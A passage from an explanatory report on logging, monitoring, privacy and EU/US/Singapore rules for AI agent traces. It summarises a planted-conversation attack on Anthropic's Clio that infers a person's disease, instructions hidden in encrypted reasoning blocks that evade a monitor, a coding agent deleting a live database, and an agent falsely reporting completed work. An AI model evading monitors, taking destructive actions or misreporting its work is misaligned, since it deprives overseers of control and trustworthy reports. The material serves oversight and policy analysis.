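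Redaction can also remove evidence. If the trace shows supplier 418's old and new bank details as two black bars, nobody can see that they differ. Storing a fingerprint of each account number allows a comparison, but an ordinary computer can calculate the fingerprints of all 100 million eight-digit numbers in minutes to find the match. The recorder therefore has to include a secret key in the calculation and store that key separately from the trace.

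**Short retention** limits leaks because a deleted record can't leak. *The AI Observability Leak* reports that the tracing service LangSmith keeps ordinary traces for 14 days, but keeps a trace for 400 days if a user attaches any feedback to it, even a "thumbs down". Customers of the hosted version can't change either period. Supplier 418 phoned after a week, so the trace would still have been there. If the supplier had waited three weeks, the trace would have been gone unless someone had attached feedback to it.

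Records may also be kept longer than deletion dates and logging settings suggest. Microsoft suspends permanent deletion of AI messages when a mailbox is under a legal hold, and Chan and colleagues found that Google's "no logging" option for business customers kept logs for 72 hours. It makes sense to keep the short record of payments and other outside actions for a long time, and the bulky contents for weeks.

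**Live monitoring without storage.** Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging service that deletes abusive messages as they arrive but keeps no copy of anyone's chats. If the monitor allows the change to supplier 418, nobody can recheck that action with a better monitor next week or find out how many similar changes were missed. Appeals are also hard, because a person reviewing a blocked action will have little to look at. Keeping only the flagged actions solves the problem with appeals, but nobody can recheck the actions that the monitor allowed.

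### How Clio summarises conversations that nobody reads

Aggregate analysis tries to learn from records without showing them to anyone. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes down a few attributes, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details.
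2. Software turns these descriptions into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A second model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

An analyst using Clio sees only the output of its last stage, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can also find misuse that no single conversation would reveal. Anthropic used it to uncover a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, and banned the accounts.

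Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because its output is free text. Tamkin and colleagues relied on its combined privacy layers and on testing, which found no private information in the final clusters from 5,000 conversations. That test didn't include attempts to break the system, but Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy they ran themselves. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, plants conversations in the data, and reads the published summaries to learn the person's disease.

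With Claude models and 1,000 ordinary conversations, the attacker named the right disease for 39 of 100 invented patients. A model that guessed from the known facts alone got 22 right. A more cautious version of the attack answered for only 17 patients but was right each time. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version named the disease for 2 of 100 patients, again without a wrong answer. These tests skipped the final audit of the summaries, which missed major leaks when tested separately.

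Anthropic (2026) has since let three outside research groups run studies with the tool, each on roughly 250,000 conversations, and has published the aggregated results. Imperial College London ran an audit and couldn't re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover attacks in which an outsider plants conversations and then reads the published summaries. Anthropic questions how practical such an attack is, and the risk looks small for most users. But an attack that succeeds only 2% of the time still lets the attacker learn some people's illnesses with confidence.

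In the pilot, the groups wrote questions that Claude answered for each conversation. Badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to catch the mistakes. Anthropic had the groups practise on a public dataset, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations.

Anthropic published most categories that showed people breaking its rules. It altered or removed those that described how people got round its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of each study, and told the researchers which ones and why. This seems a sensible way to inform the public without informing attackers, although it lets the company being studied decide what to withhold.

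### What isolated actions leave out

Privacy and technical limits can also force analysts to look at actions one at a time. Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible and that 73% had some human involvement. A model made these judgements, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking them against the raw data.

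Such a study would classify each step of the October fraud separately: reading the invoice as harmless, changing the supplier's bank details as reversible, and paying the supplier as routine. The steps are a theft only as a sequence. An analysis of single actions can show how often agents edit payment details, but not how often those edits come from a forged document.

A deployer could attach the same random number to all the calls in one run, which would restore their order without naming the customer. This would reduce privacy somewhat, because a long sequence of actions is easier to recognise than a single one. For example, a run that involves the same 60 suppliers every month could belong to only one firm.

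### Watching employees through their agents

Employers can already read much of what staff ask AI systems to do. If an employer has turned on auditing, Microsoft automatically records prompts to its Copilot assistant and the files Copilot opened. It keeps these logs for 180 days by default. Retention policies can also copy the messages into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. The same search covers some other companies' products, including ChatGPT Enterprise.

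There is much less evidence of what employers do with these records. Illingworth (2026) writes in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that no employer has been shown to have disciplined anyone over the contents of their chats with a company AI tool. That may only mean no such case has become public.

Older forms of monitoring give some reason for concern. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a clinic that timed a pharmacist's appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. It also cites an investigation by three universities that found some common monitoring programs had passed workers' personal data to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. An agent's trace contains more detail than a list of appointment times, and managers are tempted to measure whatever is easy to count.

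In April 2026 Meta was planning to record US employees' keystrokes, clicks and occasional screenshots to train future agents, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* then revealed that anyone inside the company could open the data. Meta replied that it had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had no sign of improper access. By September it had suspended the programme after the leak and staff protests, as Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported. A store of agent traces would need the same protection as this employee data.

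An employer that wants traces for safety should therefore say so in advance and not use them to rate individuals. If the finance-systems team needs to know whether approvals have become careless, figures for the whole department are usually enough. The clerk should also be able to read their own record, because it is their best defence if someone blames them for the change to supplier 418.

### Identifiers that follow a person across sites

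An identifier that lets a bank hold an agent to account also lets other services recognise its user. Suppose the clerk has a personal agent that shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a travel site and a job board. If the three combine their records, they can work out that somebody with a particular illness is planning to move abroad. Clearing the browser's cookies wouldn't prevent this, because the agent shows the same identifier on the next visit.

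The obvious remedy is to give the agent a different identifier for each service. The deployer keeps the list that connects them and opens it only for a justified request about a specific incident. This stops services from casually matching their records, though an email address or payment card can still link the visits. It also weakens security. A service that bans a fraudulent agent can't warn other services about it, because the agent has a different identifier at each one. Holding the list also makes the deployer a more attractive target for attackers.

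Some services only need to know that a user meets a condition, such as being over 18, and not who the user is. *πCreds* (2026) describes a protocol in which a language model, running in a sealed part of a server, examines a person's private data and issues a signed credential. The data arrives encrypted, so the server's owner can't read it. The service would learn the model's conclusion without seeing the evidence. But it would have to trust both the sealed hardware and the model's judgement, and the model could misjudge a doctored document.

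Separate identifiers seem like the right default for purchases and bookings. A bank has a stronger case for using a lasting identifier, since it already knows who the customer is.

### Should developers hide a model's reasoning?

Developers have a commercial motive to hide their models' reasoning, because competitors can use it to train their own models. In one experiment that Panfilov and colleagues cite, researchers trained a small model on reasoning they had reconstructed from another model's answers and summaries. It scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone.

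There are also safety reasons to hide a model's reasoning from customers. The reasoning may contain dangerous details that the answer leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 for advice to car makers on preventing theft. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning included how thieves steal particular cars. Hiding such text also reduces the pressure on developers to train models to write presentable reasoning. Such training could make the reasoning less useful to monitors.

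Most of the drawbacks fall on the operator. It receives a summary, which *TRACE* (2026) notes may not match the underlying computation. It also stores encrypted blocks that it can't search for passwords, so it can share a session safely only by deleting the blocks. Panfilov and colleagues also showed that an attacker could plant instructions in such a block, where a monitor that reads only the visible conversation wouldn't find them.

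A compromise is possible because the level of detail and the number of records disclosed can be set separately. The developer can run a monitor on the original reasoning and send the operator its warnings. After a serious incident, an independent investigator could read the reasoning from that run, under a duty of confidence. Outsiders would then see a lot of detail from very few records, which is of little use to a competitor. Operators would still have to trust the developer's monitor day to day. Full disclosure might also help them less than they hope, since some of the GPT-5 reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues decoded was barely legible.

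To reduce accidental leaks, the developer could keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a reference number. That takes more storage and leaves the developer holding more of the customer's secrets. Alternatively, the developer could tie each encrypted block to one user and one conversation, so that a stolen block is useless elsewhere.

### Cooperation between agents of different firms

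Suppose the manufacturer's agent negotiates a steel price with a supplier's agent. Each firm has a price limit that it must not reveal, and neither wants the other to read its agent's instructions. The A2A protocol hides each agent's workings from the other, but the messages themselves may reveal too much.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) provides some evidence from groups of communicating agents. Once an agent stated a secret, the secret spread to other agents. When the agents' messages didn't state it, the researchers found no confirmed case in which someone could piece it together in 179,098 tests, including 172,949 attempts to combine two agents' views. They warn that other data or cleverer strategies might give a different result. A rival in a real negotiation can also probe, for example by raising its price a little each day until the other agent refuses.

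No agent that talks to outsiders should have access to the manufacturer's maximum price. A separate internal program can hold that figure and answer only yes or no to each offer. The negotiating agent then can't disclose the figure, even if a message tricks it into trying.

The firms also need a way to settle disputes without opening their logs to each other. Each can keep its own hash-chained log and send the other only the latest hash at agreed intervals. If they later disagree about what the agents promised, a neutral examiner can read both logs, use the hashes to check that nobody has rewritten them, and report only the finding. Until then, neither firm can detect problems that are visible only by comparing the two logs.

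## What do laws and official guidelines require to be logged or disclosed?

No law requires every AI agent to keep logs, though a neutral examiner can settle a dispute between two firms only if both kept theirs. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems and don't start until December 2027. The Act's broader duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026.

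### Providers, deployers and dates

The AI Act divides duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which is not what most writers on agents mean by the word. In the October job, the accounting-software company would be the provider and the manufacturer would be the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation can be a deployer without controlling the technology, as long as it decides how and for what purposes to use it. Employees who follow its instructions aren't separate deployers, so the clerk has no duties under the Act. A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both provider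 and deployer.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it has a sensitive use. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas that include such uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Reconciling invoices isn't among them, so the Act would not have required anyone to log the October job.

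The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July, postponed most of the high-risk rules. These are the duties that matter most for agents, with their current dates:

| Duty | Who has it | Which systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure people know they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Provider | Those that interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
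| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | High-risk | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider | High-risk | The same |
| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | High-risk | The same |
| Assign people to oversee the system, and monitor it (Article 26) | Deployer | High-risk | The same |

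The rules for sensitive uses were originally due to take effect in August 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

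Some agents will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after the rules take effect. If a private company's system is already in use by the relevant date, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent released in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the logs the rules require. Agents change often, which should bring many of them under the rules eventually, but providers will probably argue about whether a new model or an extra tool counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

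### What the logs must contain

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list specific fields to log, so providers must decide which events serve those purposes and could reasonably reach different answers.

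Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, has a minimum list of what logs must contain. They must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. No similar list requires a hiring agent's log to include its tool calls, its subagents or the person who approved a rejection, though a provider may need some of these to meet the general purposes. The Commission has to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2027, which should provide more detail.

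The EU AI Act requires both providers (*Article 19*) and deployers (*Article 26*) to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If an employer rents a hiring agent that runs on the provider's servers, the employer may control little more than a list of results, and most of the duty then falls on the provider. A log held by a third company, such as the supplier of the underlying model, may fall outside both articles.

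The Act leaves companies to fill that gap by contract. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its model, tools or other components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The Act doesn't specifically entitle a provider to the model's original reasoning, so a provider that needs that reasoning to explain a rejection should ask for it before signing.

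### Oversight by people

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and intervene or stop it. Deployers must choose the overseers and give them the training, authority and support they need.

This differs from requiring approval for each action. An employer could comply by having someone watch the system and step in. Neither article requires a record of what an approver saw or how long they looked. The Act addresses whether approval works in practice mainly by warning about overreliance.

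Deployers still need evidence that somebody is overseeing the system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that many teams point to an organisation chart as evidence. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should make them intervene, whom they should alert, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is good advice, but it is the association's interpretation, and the Act contains no such list.

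### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers far more agents than the Act's high-risk rules, because it applies regardless of a system's risk level. Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people to tell them it is an AI, no later than the start of the interaction. The exceptions are cases where this is obvious and some law-enforcement systems.

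The Commission's guidelines go further than the Act's wording by saying that agents should disclose the person or firm they are acting for, as well as the fact that they are AI. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to whoever instructs it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports its results. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The duty to name the person or firm behind the agent is therefore less secure than the duty to disclose that the agent is an AI.

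Suppose R-17 emails a supplier's bookkeeper to ask for a missing invoice. The bookkeeper can reply, so the email should begin with a notice that an AI agent is writing for the manufacturer. The email would probably still need the notice if the clerk had only glanced at the draft, because the Commission makes an exception only where people have properly reviewed the text and sent it themselves as the main correspondents.

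An agent identifier in the message header wouldn't be enough either, because the bookkeeper can't see it. The guidelines also reject notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, vague words such as "assistant", and general statements that a website uses AI. They suggest verifiable credentials, such as those in the EU's digital identity wallets, as one way for an agent to prove its identity.

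Article 50's disclosure duty doesn't cover requests between machines if their output isn't meant to reach a person. For example, R-17 doesn't have to identify itself when it requests October's payments from the bank's software. The law therefore protects the bookkeeper from mistaking an agent for a person, but lets the bank set its own rules for requests that can move money.

### An agent that screens job applicants

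An employer's agent that reads 300 applications, interviews 60 people by chat and recommends ten to a manager is very likely high-risk under the EU AI Act. A tool that materially influences hiring may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and an agent that scores applicants almost certainly does. The Commission's draft guidelines also discuss agentic systems and this exemption (Management Solutions, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*).

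At present, the AI Act requires notice only for the 60 people in the chat interviews. The other 240 never interact with the agent, so Article 50 doesn't require the provider to ensure they know about it. From December 2027, the employer will have to tell all 300 that it is using the system to help make decisions about them. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of the deployer's duties, states that an employer must also notify affected workers and their representatives when it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

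Suppose one of the 240 complains eight months later that the agent discounted her years of part-time work. If the employer kept the log for only the six-month minimum, it may already have deleted it. But the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and one purpose of a hiring log is to examine complaints. An employer that expects complaints after six months should keep the relevant parts for longer.

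Even if the log survives, it might not be enough to resolve her complaint. It could record events such as a score of 41 and a rejection but omit the text the agent read and the instructions it followed. Researchers would find it even harder to detect bias across many employers, because Article 12 doesn't require providers to log the same fields.

### An agent that writes code

The Act's list of sensitive uses doesn't include writing software, so its logging, retention and oversight duties don't apply to ordinary coding agents. They wouldn't apply even to an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's live database. If such a deletion destroyed customers' personal data, European data protection law might require the company to report it to a regulator as a breach.

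Article 50 covers coding agents, and the Commission names them among its examples. But the Commission treats the artificial nature of code assistants as obvious if they are available only to professional developers. A product that anyone can sign up for fits that exception less easily. The exception also depends on who interacts with the agent. If a coding agent comments on a volunteer's open-source project, the volunteer may not know that software wrote the comment. The agent should therefore disclose that it is an AI and who it is working for.

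The Omnibus gives regulators another way to obtain a coding agent's records. When one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, the EU's AI Office is generally the only body that enforces the Act against that provider. The office can demand explanations, inspect premises, copy records and order the company to retain any data needed to assess its compliance. This power is a weak substitute for a standing duty to keep logs, because an order to retain data can't recover traces the company has already deleted.

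### Six months of logs and the duty to delete

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits personal data to what a purpose requires and forbids keeping it longer than necessary. The hiring agent's trace contains a lot of this data, including CVs, interview answers and perhaps remarks about an illness. The employer must therefore keep the logs that the AI Act requires while being able to justify all the personal data in them under the GDPR.

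The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from some specific exceptions. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. This is slightly circular, because the GDPR allows companies to keep data when another law requires it, and limits a person's right to have such data erased. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That seems the most natural reading, though no regulator or court has endorsed it.

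The employer can reduce this conflict by keeping records of events longer than their contents. Article 12 requires events to be logged, so the log kept longer could record that the agent scored applicant 117 at 10:04 under version 3 of the criteria, and that a named manager confirmed the rejection. The employer could then delete the CV and the interview sooner. However, an investigator may need the CV to judge whether the score was fair, and the applicant number is still personal data as long as someone can link it to a name.

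Checking whether the agent rejects more people from one ethnic group requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. The Omnibus adds an Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers use such data where detecting bias strictly requires it and other data, including synthetic data, won't do. They must pseudonymise it, restrict and document access, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. The same conditions would suit the sensitive contents of an agent's trace, but the article doesn't cover general monitoring.

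For agents that aren't high-risk, the GDPR limits how much personal data an operator may keep about the October job or a coding session, but the AI Act sets no minimum. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise deleting everything within weeks. The operator can still keep the record of a changed bank account for longer, since investigating fraud is a legitimate purpose, but it should record that reason before any complaint.

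### The United States and Singapore

The United States has no general federal law on what agents must log. Several bills in Congress would put duties on developers of the most advanced models, but none has become law. NIST's work on agent identity is voluntary guidance.

Some state laws are stricter than the EU's on particular points. Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, eight times the EU's minimum. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions. Employers using the hiring agent therefore already have duties in these states, while comparable EU duties won't apply for another year. For the coding agent, the closest rule is probably California's ban on using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something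 or influence their vote. Because the ban covers only this kind of deception, an unlabelled comment on a software project would normally be lawful. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to log each agent's actions.

Singapore's government published a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions, giving it an identity linked to someone responsible, deciding which steps need a person's approval, and monitoring the agent after release. The framework is voluntary, but it fits operators' needs much better than the AI Act does.

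### What developers disclose

Developers publish little that the law doesn't require. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey, examined 30 agents using public documents and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. Most of the agents didn't identify themselves as AI to users or third parties by default. For many of the business products, it was unclear from the public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs.

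A company may have safeguards it hasn't documented publicly, since it may show its monitoring tools only to paying customers. The index also predates August, when Article 50 took effect, so more agents sold in Europe should now identify themselves as AI. Article 50 will have less effect on the other gaps, because it doesn't require providers to publish safety tests or describe their monitoring.

### What is left to contract

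| Information | Binding EU rules | Official advice | Left to contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | People must know that they are dealing with an AI | Say on whose behalf the agent acts | Which instance acted, and its delegation chain |
| Task | Providers of high-risk systems must document the intended purpose | Singapore recommends setting limits on an agent in advance | What a user asked for in a particular run |
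| Progress | High-risk systems must log events relevant to risk and monitoring | Agents should identify themselves as AI when they report | Whether the report is true, and how anyone checks it |
| Approval state | High-risk systems need capable human overseers | Singapore recommends approval at chosen points | Who approved an action, what they saw and when the approval expires |

The rules are strongest on identity, though they require disclosing only that an AI is acting, and weakest on what an agent reports about its progress. An agent could comply with Article 50 by announcing that it is an AI and still falsely report that it had reconciled every invoice. Consumer law might help a member of the public if a company misled them about its product, but the manufacturer would have to rely mainly on its contract with the accounting-software company.

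That contract should cover what the Act omits: which actions the provider logs, how long each side keeps the records, how quickly the manufacturer can get a full trace, and who checks the agent's reports. It should also cover the model supplier's records, because the manufacturer probably has no direct contract with that supplier.
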